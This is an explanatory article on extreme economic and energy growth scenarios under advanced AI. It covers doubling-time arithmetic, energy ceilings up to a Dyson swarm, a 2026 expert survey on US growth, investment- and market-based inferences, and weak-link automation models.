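# Extreme growth and energy scenarios under advanced AI, from 10% annual US growth to a Dyson swarm

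## Growth rates, doubling times and amounts of energy

Extreme growth scenarios are forecasts and thought experiments in which advanced artificial intelligence (AI) makes the economy, and usually its energy use, grow far faster than today. They range from 10% annual growth in US output to a Dyson swarm, in which machines surround the Sun with a very large number of separate solar collectors that together capture much of its light. Most economists expect future growth to stay close to its historical trend. Economists, engineers, AI researchers and physicists describe these scenarios in different units (per cent a year, doublings, terawatt-hours and watts), but a few conversions make them comparable.

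### Output and doubling time

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the finished goods and services a country produces in a year. A loaf of bread counts, but the flour in it isn't counted again. Gross world product (GWP) is the same sum for the whole world. Economists adjust for inflation before they compare years, so growth means more output, not higher prices.

The growth rate is the percentage by which output rises from one year to the next. For the world it was 3.1% in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*, a review by the International Energy Agency. Since each year's growth builds on the last, small differences in the rate turn into enormous differences in size, and the doubling time shows this better than the percentage does. If output grows by a fraction g each year, it is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years. Setting that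 equal to 2 and solving for t gives

doubling time = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. At 2% a year output doubles in 35 years, at 10% in 7.3 years, at 30% in 2.6 years and at 100% in one year. The 3.1% of 2025 works out at about 23 years. After a quarter of a century, an economy growing at 2% is 1.6 times its original size. At 10% it is 11 times as large, at 30% about 700 times, and at 100% some 34 million times.

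In the literature on AI and growth, "explosive growth" usually means that gross world product grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times the modern rate.

### Energy, power and what the statistics count

Power is the rate at which energy is used. A 1,000-watt heater left on for an hour uses one kilowatt-hour of energy. Statisticians measure a country's energy use in terawatt-hours (TWh), each a billion kilowatt-hours, or exajoules (EJ), each about 278 TWh. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing a year's terawatt-hours by 8,760 gives the average power in terawatts (TW), or trillions of watts.

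World energy supply was 600.31 EJ in 2025, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). That is about 167,000 TWh, or a steady 19 TW. The Energy Institute counts only commercially traded fuels, which excludes gathered firewood. Other totals are higher. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) starts from 633 EJ a year, or 20 TW, and some compilations give around 180,000 TWh (20.5 TW). The gap between the lowest and highest of these figures is only about a tenth of one doubling, so 20 TW is accurate enough for comparing scenarios.

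The 20 TW is primary energy, which means the heat in coal, oil and gas before they are burned, plus the output of nuclear plants, dams, wind turbines and solar panels. Fossil fuels make up 86% of it, but much of their heat is lost. The Energy Institute estimates that power stations that burn fuel turn an average of 41% of its heat into electricity, whereas the statistics count wind and solar by the electricity they deliver. Only about a third of all primary energy ends up as useful energy, such as the motion of a car or the light in a room. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* concludes that the real contribution of fossil fuels to the economy is therefore far below 86%.

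Electricity generation is 19% of total energy supply, or roughly 3.6 TW. The world's data centres used 788 TWh in 2025, an average of 0.09 TW, which is about 0.5% of total energy supply.

### From today's use to the whole output of the Sun

Energy scenarios span many orders of magnitude, so they are easier to compare in doublings than in terawatts. The number of doublings between two levels is the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. A tenfold rise is about 3.3 doublings, and a thousandfold rise is about 10.

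Two natural limits lie beyond that. The first is the sunlight that reaches the Earth, roughly 170,000 TW, which is 13 doublings above present use. The second is the Sun's whole output, 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is 44 doublings above present use. The Earth catches only about one part in 2.2 billion of that output, so 31 of the 44 doublings lie between the first limit and the second.

Multiplying the doublings by the doubling time gives the years. The table supposes that energy use grows exactly as fast as output.

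| Level of energy use | Power | Doublings from 20 TW | Years at 2% | Years at 10% | Years at 30% | Years at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times today's | 200 TW | 3.3 | 116 | 24 | 9 | 3.3 |
| A thousand times today's | 20,000 TW | 10 | 350 | 73 | 26 | 10 |
| All sunlight reaching Earth | 170,000 TW | 13 | 455 | 95 | 34 | 13 |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10^14 TW | 44 | 1,540 | 320 | 116 | 44 |

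The 2% column roughly matches history. Nachtrieb and Smith report that world energy consumption grew by an average of 2.14% a year between 1964 and 2024. At 10% a year, the thousandfold rise takes about 73 years, and reaching the Sun's whole output takes about 320.

The starting point has little effect on the times in the table. Suppose that an economy run on solar electricity wasted nothing and needed only a third of today's primary energy for the same services. It would start from under 7 TW and reach every level in the table 1.6 doublings later, a delay of about 12 years at 10% annual growth. Collector losses would bring the usable ceiling closer, by 2.3 doublings if panels turned a fifth of the light into electricity. Over three centuries, both corrections matter much less than a change in the growth rate.

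Some authors use a continuous growth rate, which gives shorter times. Nachtrieb and Smith use the formula D(t) = D(0) × exp(rt), where D is demand and r is the growth rate at each instant, and calculate the time to reach any ceiling as t = k/r. Here k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the ceiling to present demand, which is 9.1 for the sunlight reaching Earth and 30.6 for the Sun's total output. With r at 0.10, demand reaches the Sun's total output in 306 years, compared with 320 in the table. The time is shorter because growth also compounds within the year, so an r of 0.10 corresponds to slightly more than 10% a year. The relative difference is larger at higher rates. At 100%, the continuous formula gives 31 years instead of 44.

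These calculations take the growth rate as given, so they are not forecasts. Nachtrieb and Smith, who works at the rocket company Blue Origin, base their rate on AI's growth. They put AI's share of world electricity at 1.5% in 2024 and its recent growth at 15% a year, and ask what would happen if total energy demand eventually grew at that rate. Demand would then reach the Sun's total output in about 200 years.

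This extrapolates a long way from a small number. Solar generation also grew by about 30% in 2025. At that rate it would exceed all of today's electricity generation in less than ten years, but this does not imply that total generation will grow by 30% a year. Small parts of a system often grow fast for a while. Nachtrieb and Smith list several things that could slow AI down first, including electricity prices and more efficient hardware.

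Oil provides a precedent in a much larger part of the system. World oil consumption was growing by 7.8% a year before 1973, according to the Energy Institute, and at that pace it would have reached its 2025 level by the mid-1980s. Growth fell to 2.2% a year after the oil-exporting countries raised their prices.

### Why energy use need not keep pace with GDP

Over the past 75 years the world economy grew 14-fold and energy demand only six-fold, on the Energy Institute's figures. That is 3.8 doublings of output against 2.6 of energy. The amount of energy used per unit of GDP, which economists call energy intensity, has been falling, and the three quantities hang together by a simple identity:

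1 + energy growth = (1 + GDP growth) × (1 − fall in intensity)

In 2025 world GDP rose by 3.1% and energy demand by 1.3%, so energy intensity, the energy used per unit of GDP, fell by nearly 2%. The IEA notes that this fall was in line with the average for 2010 to 2019 and faster than the 1.3% a year between 2019 and 2024. Electricity demand grew by about 3%, almost exactly as fast as GDP.

The IEA now expects energy intensity to fall faster in 2026, by 3%, because the blockade of the Strait of Hormuz has cut oil and gas supplies, according to Infobae's *La eficiencia energética se acelera este año* (2026), a Spanish-language wire story. World energy demand would then stay flat while GDP grows by around 3%, as Portfolio's *Sorsfordító lehet az olaj- és gázársokk, véget érhet az energiapazarlás kora* (2026), a Hungarian account of the same IEA study, reports. Part of the fall comes from households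 and firms being forced to use less. The largest drop in any single year since 1965, 3.3% in 1980, also followed an oil shock. In normal times, the record supports a steady fall of about 2% a year at most.

If energy use per unit of output fell by 2% a year, an efficiency gain of the size seen so far, it would cancel the growth in energy use in an economy growing by 2%, and none of the increases in the 2% column of the table would happen. With output growing by 10%, energy use would still rise by 7.8% a year (1.10 × 0.98 = 1.078), the same pace as oil before 1973, and the thousandfold rise would take 92 years instead of 73. At 30% growth, the efficiency gain would delay the thousandfold rise by only two or three years.

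It is uncertain whether the gains would stay that size. Faster technical progress might well produce more efficient machines, and an economy that grew mainly by selling better software or medical advice could add a lot of value with little energy. Efficiency is harder to improve in factories. According to Portfolio, industry's energy intensity has fallen by less than 0.5% a year on average since 2019. The larger scenarios are about physical production, with robots building factories and factories building solar panels, so it seems reasonable as a first guess to assume that energy use grows as fast as output in those scenarios.

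### The Kardashev scale

Writers on the far scenarios often use a scale that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964 for ranking technological civilizations by their power use. In the version that Centauri Dreams' *Toward Kardashev Type I* (2022) sets out, Type I stands at 10^16 watts, Type II at 10^26 and Type III at 10^36, which correspond loosely to the resources of a planet, a star and a galaxy. The American astronomer Carl Sagan filled the gaps with a formula:

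K = (log10 P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Every tenth of a point is a factor of ten. Humanity used 1.90 × 10^13 watts in 2018, which gives K = 0.728. People easily misread that as 73% of the way to Type I. The scale is logarithmic, and actual power use was about one five-hundredth of the Type I level. A thousandfold rise from 20 TW would bring K to 1.03, and the whole output of the Sun is 2.06.

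The verbal definitions of Type I and Type II do not quite match the numerical thresholds. All the sunlight reaching Earth is 17 times the Type I threshold, and the Type II threshold is only about a quarter of the Sun's output. A forecast date for reaching "Type I" can therefore shift by four doublings, or about 30 years at 10% growth, depending on which definition is meant.

Estimated dates for the same milestone also vary with the method. In a paper discussed on Centauri Dreams, Jonathan Jiang of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and his colleagues used official energy projections and the limits on each fuel to estimate that the world will reach Type I in 2371. That implies average growth in energy use of about 1.8% a year. At 10% a year, the world would get there in about 65 years.

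### AGI, full automation and the seven scenarios

Two terms describe the technology that is supposed to make such growth possible. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the cognitive work humans do, at a competitive cost. The definition includes cost because a system that did an accountant's job for ten times an accountant's salary would change the economy little. Forecasters set different thresholds for AGI, so two forecasts of "AGI by 2035" may refer to systems with different capabilities.

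Full automation is a stronger condition than AGI because it requires machines that can do every task needed for production, including physical ones. AGI could design a power station, but people might still have to pour the concrete.

In ascending order of scale, the seven scenarios are:

1. The output of the United States grows by 10% a year.
2. Gross world product grows by 30% a year or more.
3. An automated industry doubles its output every year.
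4. Solar power equipment produces enough energy to rebuild itself within weeks.
5. World energy use rises a thousandfold, to a level at which waste heat becomes a problem for the planet.
6. Data centres and solar power stations move into orbit.
7. Machines take the planet Mercury apart and build a Dyson swarm from it.

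## Ten per cent annual growth in the United States: forecasts and track record

The US economy has grown by more than 10% in a year only during the recovery from the Great Depression and during the Second World War. Since 1950, no decade has averaged even half that rate. A long run of 10% growth from AI would be unprecedented in a country that was already rich.

### The American record

Growth averaged a little over 4% a year in the 1950s and about 4.5% in the 1960s. It stayed slightly above 3% in each of the next three decades and then dropped to around 2%. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, put the average at 4.06% for 1951 to 1973 and 2.39% for 2021 to 2025. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the same study, no ten-year period since 1992–2001 has averaged more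 than 3.5%. The population grew faster in the postwar decades than it does now, so 4% growth today would mean a larger gain per person than it did then.

US output rose by more than 15% in each of the war years 1941, 1942 and 1943. In 1940 roughly one worker in seven was still unemployed, and many factories had spare capacity. The government put both to work, drew women into industry and eventually bought more than two-fifths of the country's output. When the wartime buying stopped, output fell by over a tenth in 1946.

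The war shows that a large economy can convert its factories and add workers fast enough to grow by 15% a year. But that growth drew on idle people and machines, a reserve that a country can use up only once. People who expect 10% growth from AI would reply that AI systems are a new supply of workers that doesn't run out. That reply is fair if the systems can do the work. The war suggests that output responds quickly when labour suddenly becomes plentiful, but it isn't evidence about whether AI will supply that labour.

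### Catch-up growth in East Asia

Several East Asian economies grew at close to 10% for decades. Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, list the factor by which output per person grew in each. The annual rates in the last column follow from their figures.

| Economy | Period | Multiple of output per person | Implied growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
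| Japan | 1945–1970 | 10 | 9.6% |
| South Korea | 1960–1990 | 13 | 8.9% |
| Singapore | 1965–1990 | 8 | 8.7% |
| Taiwan | 1960–1990 | 10 | 8.0% |
| China | 1990–2020 | 10 | 8.0% |

These multiples are probably somewhat high. In the same list, American output per person grows 1.5-fold between 1995 and 2005, which would require 4.1% growth a year. This contradicts the Forecasting Research Institute's statement that even total output has not grown by more than 3.5% a year in any decade since 1992–2001. However, the rates in the table exclude population growth, which would make total growth higher, and in their best years these economies did grow by more than 10%.

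All of them started far behind the technological frontier, the best methods in use anywhere in the world. They could buy machines that others had invented, copy factories that already worked and move farm workers into them. Growth slowed as they caught up. The United States has nobody to copy, so it must invent improvements or add more capital and labour.

East Asia's experience weakens one objection to the 10% forecast, that ports, power stations and factories can't be built that fast. It shows that an economy can keep up that pace of building for thirty years if people know what to build. Proponents of rapid growth think AI would invent new methods and do much of the work, so research would no longer hold back a frontier economy and it could grow as fast as one that is catching up.

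### A survey of economists and AI experts

Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and Kuusela, of the Forecasting Research Institute, ran a detailed survey on the question with their colleagues between October 2025 and February 2026. They surveyed 69 economists, 27 people working at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Most of the results combine the two AI groups into 52 "AI experts".

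Karger and colleagues' questionnaire took about eight hours on average. They paid the experts $100 an hour and went back to people whose answers contradicted each other. But few of the 4,866 experts they contacted took part, and the final sample was 121. The economists who answered were younger and more European than those invited, so the researchers weighted the answers to correct for this. Only two came from the pool of famous economists, which included the Nobel laureates, so the Forecasting Research Institute's description of the group as "leading economists" is a bit generous.

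Everyone first gave an all-things-considered forecast of US growth, then forecast it under each of three assumptions about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030.

- Slow: AI is a capable assistant. It handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- Moderate: AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days. Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can.
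- Rapid: AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It compresses years of research into months or days, outperforms all freelance programmers and paralegals, and runs robots that can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could deliver it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe what AI could do, but the respondents had to judge how quickly firms would adopt it. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

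The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth. The last column is the median of the respondents' 90th percentiles, the level that each person thought growth had a 10% chance of exceeding.

| Group | Chance of rapid scenario | All things considered, 2025–29 | All things considered, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2025–29 | Rapid, 2045–49 | Rapid, 2045–49, 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
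| Economists | 14.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| AI experts | 16.1% | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% | 9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| General public | 18.1% | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.1% |

The economists' 2.5% forecast is already fairly optimistic. Karger and colleagues compared it with nine official and private forecasts. Eight of these are between 1.9% and 2.1% for the rest of this decade, and the two that extend to the late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

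Forecasts for growth in the rapid scenario appear as both "around 4%" and 3.5%, and both figures are for the late 2040s. The economists alone give a median of 3.5%, and pooling them with the AI experts raises it to 4.0%. The 3.5% is easy to misread because it is also the pooled experts' figure for 2025–29.

### How likely the respondents think 10% is

Even if AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030, the median economist expects the economy to grow more slowly in the late 2040s than it did in the 1960s. The economists' 80% interval for growth in the late 2040s is 1.0% to 7.0%, which excludes 10% growth.

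That interval describes the median respondent, and individual forecasts vary widely. A quarter of the economists set their own 90th percentile at 10% or more, so they see at least a one-in-ten chance of double-digit growth if AI advances rapidly. When Karger and colleagues combined all the economists' answers for the rapid scenario into one probability distribution, growth above 10% had a probability of about 5%. Multiplying this by the 14% chance of the rapid scenario gives roughly 0.7%, and the slower scenarios would add very little to the overall probability.

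The AI experts are much more divided than the economists. Their median for the rapid scenario is 5.3%, but a quarter of them gave 10% or more as their central forecast, and a quarter put their 90th percentile at 15.9% or above. About a tenth of their combined distribution lies above 10% growth. Only 47 experts answered this question, and the uncertainty range for their median is 3.5% to 7.0%, so the gap between the two groups could be smaller or larger than it looks.

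A second panel, which answered a shorter version of the questions in February 2026, gave somewhat higher forecasts. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, against 10% in the main survey. Under that scenario, the panel's median economist expected 4.0% growth by the late 2040s. Its AI experts expected 6.0%, with a 90th percentile of 10.1%, so 10% growth was just inside the typical AI expert's 80% range.

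### Why the economists expect so little

The economists most often cited slow adoption to explain their low numbers. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity, and firms will also need time to reorganize around AI. "Power plants and robots need to be built first," one of them wrote. Others pointed to an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of chips and energy. Several doubted that any developed economy could sustain double-digit growth, since none ever has.

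Slow adoption is a good argument for the years up to 2029 but a weaker one for 2045–49, when cheap, reliable AI that surpasses people at most tasks would have been around for at least fifteen years. Electrification took about 40 years to spread through American industry, so AI adoption could still be slow, but AI, unlike electric motors, could help plan its own installation. To defend a forecast of 3.5% growth for 2045–49, an economist probably needs another reason, such as regulation, people choosing to work less, or weak links (tasks that machines still can't do and that hold back everything else).

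Part of the answer is that people work less. In the rapid scenario, the economists expect labour productivity (output per hour worked) to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, faster than total output. They expect the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050.

The survey's format may also have pulled the answers down. Respondents saw charts of past growth next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have anchored the answers to history. The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so respondents may have imagined anything from AI that barely qualifies to AI that goes far beyond the threshold.

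Forecasters could disagree about how capable AI will become or about what capable AI would do to the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham has argued that the dispute is mostly about capability. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 80% of it was uncertainty within each economist's forecast. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about which scenario would happen accounted for only 0.3%.

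This result applies to economists who mostly think that even rapid AI progress would add only about a percentage point to growth. If growth barely differs between scenarios, disagreement about their probabilities can't matter much. The result therefore doesn't explain why these economists differ so much from someone who expects 10%. It does suggest that better AI alone is unlikely to change these economists' minds, because many of them forecast 3.5% growth even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at most tasks.

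The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts for 2030 mostly expected AI to produce major scientific breakthroughs. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that some of them thought US GDP might stop being a useful measure, because it is unclear whether industry in space would count towards it.

### Published estimates and public predictions

Most published estimates of AI's effect on growth are even lower. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) is a draft table of fourteen studies from 2023 to 2025, with each study's estimate of how many percentage points AI would add to annual growth. Twelve of the estimates are between 0.07 and 2.8 points. Even the largest of these would raise today's growth to only about 5%. The other two are in double digits, and both come from models of an economy in which AI eventually automates nearly all work.

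The lowest estimate, from Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.71% in total over ten years. He estimates that about 20% of tasks in the US economy are exposed to AI, and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within the decade, or 4.6% of all tasks. They save 27% of the labour cost on each of these tasks. Multiplying 4.6% by 27% gives just over 1%, and the productivity gain is smaller because labour is only part of total cost.

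The investment bank Goldman Sachs assumed that AI could take over more tasks and that firms would adopt it more widely, and estimated 1.5 percentage points a year. That is twenty times Acemoglu's figure from the same general approach, so the estimate depends heavily on the inputs.

These studies mostly estimate what a useful tool would add to the existing economy, so they don't refute a forecast of 10%. Acemoglu's inputs describe the AI of the early 2020s. Goldman Sachs left out robots and outdoor work, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, which estimates 0.15 percentage points a year, leaves out new products. If AI became able to do nearly everything, the share of tasks it affects in Acemoglu's calculation would be many times larger, and the method would be doubtful.

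Some public figures have predicted faster growth. In December 2025 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has spoken of 10 to 15% a year. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with him, expects total growth of 3 to 5%, well within the economists' range for rapid progress. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, thinks AI will add about half a percentage point to ordinary growth, which would bring the total to roughly 3%, the low end of Clark's range.

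Musk's prediction is the easiest to check because it has a date range, December 2026 to June 2027, so it has not yet failed. But when he made it, growth was far below the rate he predicted. Wachter and Wachter report that output in the fourth quarter of 2025 was 2.2% higher than a year earlier, and that AI investment accounted for about a fifth of that rise.

The investment boom would not close the gap alone. The five largest spenders plan to raise their capital spending from $381 billion in 2025 to about $755 billion in 2026. If they spent every extra dollar on American goods and labour, that would add about 1.2% to GDP. The actual contribution would be smaller, because some of the money goes to data centres abroad and to imported chips, which don't count towards US output. Double-digit growth would also need the rest of the economy to produce far more within months.

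Under Musk's wording, one unusual quarter could make the prediction technically right without providing much evidence about AI. US statisticians publish quarterly growth at an annual rate, as if the quarter's pace had continued for a year. On that measure, growth exceeded 30% in the third quarter of 2020, when businesses reopened after the first pandemic lockdowns. Growth over a full calendar year would be a better test.

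Musk extended his timeline in May 2026, when he said that the economy would probably be twice its current size in "5, maybe 6 years". That would require growth of 12 to 15% a year from the start. If growth stayed at 3% for the first two years, it would then have to average 17% a year to double output in six years, or nearly 24% to do it in five.

Ege Erdil is the lead author of a model from the research group Epoch AI in which world output grows by 30% a year by 2035. But Cunningham quotes him as saying that he doesn't personally expect the United States to average that over the next ten years, because his own timelines are longer and the model may be wrong.

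### What the investment boom implies

Companies that spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres have much more to lose from being wrong than forecasters do, so their spending might reveal what they expect. Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter, who works at the investment firm Point72, built a model on this idea. The National Bureau of Economic Research released their working paper in June 2026, and it has not been peer reviewed.

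The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector, output depends on capital and productivity, and a firm that maximizes profit wants capital in proportion to its productivity. If AI firms suddenly want 2.7 times as much capital, they must believe their productivity has risen by the same factor.

The 2.7 comes from a short calculation. Before the boom, in 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle together invested $155 billion. Wachter and Wachter assume that a quarter of AI capital wears out or becomes obsolete each year and that this investment just replaced it, so the capital stock was 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion. From 2024 to 2027 the five firms will invest about $2,452 billion. That has to cover one year's wear on the old stock, the expansion to the new level, and three years' wear on the new stock. Solving for the ratio of new capital to old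 gives

m = (I / K + 1 − d) / (1 + 3d) = (2,452 / 620 + 0.75) / 1.75 ≈ 2.7

where I is total investment, K the old capital stock and d the share that wears out each year.

The AI sector was only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so its 2.7-fold growth adds about 5% to GDP by 2030, or less than one percentage point a year. This is much more than Acemoglu's estimate but far below 10% annual growth.

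To get higher growth, Wachter and Wachter add further jumps of the same size. They assume a 50% chance of one in 2029 and the same chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Assumed probability | Extra GDP from AI | Extra growth per year, 2024–2030 | AI share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8% | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.6% | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 6.8% | 39% |

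The growth rates here are compounded over seven years. Wachter and Wachter instead divide the total by seven, so the 58% of extra GDP in their singularity scenario becomes 8.3% a year. (The total is about 40% in their introduction, but 58% in their results and abstract.) Adding ordinary growth of about 2.5% to the compounded rate, the economy would grow by roughly 9% a year over the whole period. Most of the extra output would arrive around 2029 and 2030, so growth in at least one of those years would be well above 10%.

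Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% probabilities because a coin toss represents maximum uncertainty, and the 25% chance of 10% growth follows from that choice. The 25% figure therefore doesn't measure investors' expectations. Only the first jump comes from investment data, so the spending supports only the moderate row.

Even the first jump is uncertain, because about three-quarters of the $2,452 billion is planned or estimated spending for 2026 and 2027, and none of the firms has issued formal guidance for 2027. The method also assumes that the managers are right. Wachter and Wachter discuss whether the spending could be a bubble, like the one in fibre-optic cable in the late 1990s, or a race in which each firm builds as if it will win most of the market. To test the effect of a race, they repeat the calculation for each firm as if it alone would survive. The implied jump ranges from 2.0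 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle, so the model would still predict a boom if a race alone explained the spending. But if some of the firms then failed, their data centres would add less to GDP. The method could also underestimate the jump, since cautious managers or firms protecting a monopoly would invest too little.

The same model helps show how extreme some of the industry's predictions are. Amodei has described AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies running at many times human speed. Wachter and Wachter treat this as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, or about $52 trillion in total, against a US GDP of around $30 trillion. Adding that much output would require one more jump than their singularity scenario allows. At Amodei's growth rate of 10 to 15%, it would take seven to ten years, so his two claims are at least consistent. But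 the calculation assumes that the last of the 300 million workers would produce as much as today's average worker. With a fixed supply of laboratories, customers and building sites, each additional worker would probably add less.

### What share prices imply

For the years after 2030 Wachter and Wachter turn to the stock market. A share is worth the dividends it will pay, so a high price relative to today's dividends means that investors expect those dividends to grow. In the simplest version,

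dividend growth = required return − dividend yield

The dividend yield on large American companies was 1.06% in May 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors require a return of about 8%, the sum of the 2.7% real yield on long-term government bonds and a 5-point premium for the risk of holding shares. Subtracting the dividend yield leaves dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation. They match that growth by giving the AI sector a 4% chance each year of another 2.7-fold jump.

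This is where the 7% long-run growth rate in their abstract comes from, but the figure is fragile.

Lowering the assumed risk premium by one percentage point lowers the implied growth rate by one point. Companies also return a lot of cash through share buybacks, which the dividend yield leaves out. Counting buybacks would lower the implied growth further. GDP as a whole would grow at 7% only once the AI sector made up nearly all of it. In the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, or about 1% a year, and in 44% of the simulated paths no further jump happens after 2030. Even in the singularity scenario, AI adds an average of 4.7% a year up to 2050.

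### The argument from real interest rates

The bond market offers a different test. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real (after-inflation) interest rates. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that low long-term rates therefore show that markets don't expect transformative AI soon. Halperin also co-wrote the survey.

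The textbook version of the relationship is

r = ρ + g / ψ

where r is the real interest rate, ρ measures how impatient people are, g is the expected growth of consumption, and ψ is their willingness to shift consumption from one year to another. If ψ is 1, the value Wachter and Wachter use, each extra point of expected growth raises the interest rate by one point.

Bond investors evidently don't regard 10% growth within thirty years as nearly certain. If they were sure that growth would be 2% for twenty years and then 10% for ten, they would expect it to average 4.7% over the thirty years, 2.7 points more than with steady 2% growth. The real yield on 30-year government bonds should then be about 2.7 points higher than otherwise. But the entire real yield is only 2.7%, and the US Treasury paid more than 3.5% on similar bonds in the late 1990s.

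Investors might still think 10% growth quite possible even when interest rates are low. When growth is uncertain, people also save as a precaution, which holds rates down. Wachter and Wachter calculate the size of this effect for an economy that consists almost entirely of AI, where the chance of further jumps raises average growth by about 3.7 percentage points. The safe interest rate rises by 2 points if people are only mildly averse to risk, but by only half a point if they are moderately averse, and most of the effect then shows up in the extra return that investors demand for holding shares. A half-point change is hard to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market, so low rates are much better evidence against a confident expectation of 10% growth than against a modest chance of it.

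Default risk makes it even harder to infer expected growth from government bond yields. Faster growth would make public debt easier to repay, so investors would ask for less compensation for the risk of default. For the United States, Wachter and Wachter estimate that this could offset 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points of the rise in rates.

The argument also assumes that people who buy bonds expect to share in the growth. Someone who thinks AI will take their job has a reason to save more today, even if they expect GDP to grow rapidly, and enough such savers would push interest rates down.

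## How much automation ten per cent growth would take

Many economists expect modest growth even if AI becomes very capable, like the survey respondents who forecast 3.5% a year if AI surpasses people at most tasks. Their main argument is that output depends on many kinds of work, and making some of them nearly free leaves the rest as scarce as before. The same argument can be used to estimate how much work AI would have to take over for the economy to grow by 10% a year.

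### Share times saving

Most of the low estimates rest on one accounting rule:

gain in output ≈ share of the economy affected × cost saving

If software is 2% of the economy and its price halves, the economy saves 1% of its resources and can produce about 1% more. Economists call this Hulten's theorem. It is accurate for small changes, because it holds spending shares at today's levels.

Acemoglu used this rule in 2024 to get his estimate of a 0.71% productivity gain over ten years. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel disputed some of his inputs and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times as much.

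The share of tasks is the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, complains that an unnamed Nobel laureate, presumably Acemoglu, in effect assumed AI would stay at its 2023 level for ten years. Binder notes that AI systems have since begun to produce original proofs of open mathematical problems, and that researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code.

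Automating a larger share of tasks would not be enough. If AI took over all tasks instead of Acemoglu's 4.6%, but still saved only 27% of the labour cost, his 0.71% would become 0.71% / 0.046 = 15%, or 1.4% a year. The work would also have to become far cheaper, and price changes that large would shift the spending shares.

### When part of the work becomes free

*Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post on the Conversable Economist blog by the managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, traces the idea of weak links to a 1993 model by the economist Michael Kremer. Kremer named the model after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

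How tightly weak links bind depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one kind of work can make up for less of another. At an elasticity of 0.5 the mathematics is simple:

1 / Y = a / X + b / Z

Here Y is total output, X is the amount of work done in the tasks that AI will take over, Z is the amount done in all other tasks, and a and b are fixed weights. As X grows without limit, a / X shrinks to zero, so output can't exceed Z / b however good the AI is.

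Let s be the share of all costs that went to the X tasks before AI took them over. In a competitive economy a / X makes up the same share s of 1 / Y, so b / Z makes up the remaining 1 − s. Removing the first term therefore multiplies output by

1 / (1 − s)

if everyone who used to do the automated tasks now does nothing. If they all move to the remaining tasks, the gain is larger. Suppose that all costs are wages and everyone earns the same. A share 1 − s of the workforce did the remaining tasks before, and now the whole workforce does them, so Z also rises by a factor of 1 / (1 − s). Output then rises by

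1 / (1 − s)^2

Ten years of 10% growth multiply output by 2.59. This requires AI to make 61% of all work free if the displaced workers stay idle, or 38% if they all find work in the remaining tasks. Twenty years multiply output by 6.73 and raise those shares to 85% and 61%.

These thresholds assume that AI supplies all the growth and costs nothing. If the economy would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the ten-year figures would fall to 53% and 31% and the twenty-year figures to 78% and 53%. But AI won't be free, and if it made the work ten times cheaper, the 61% threshold would rise to 68%.

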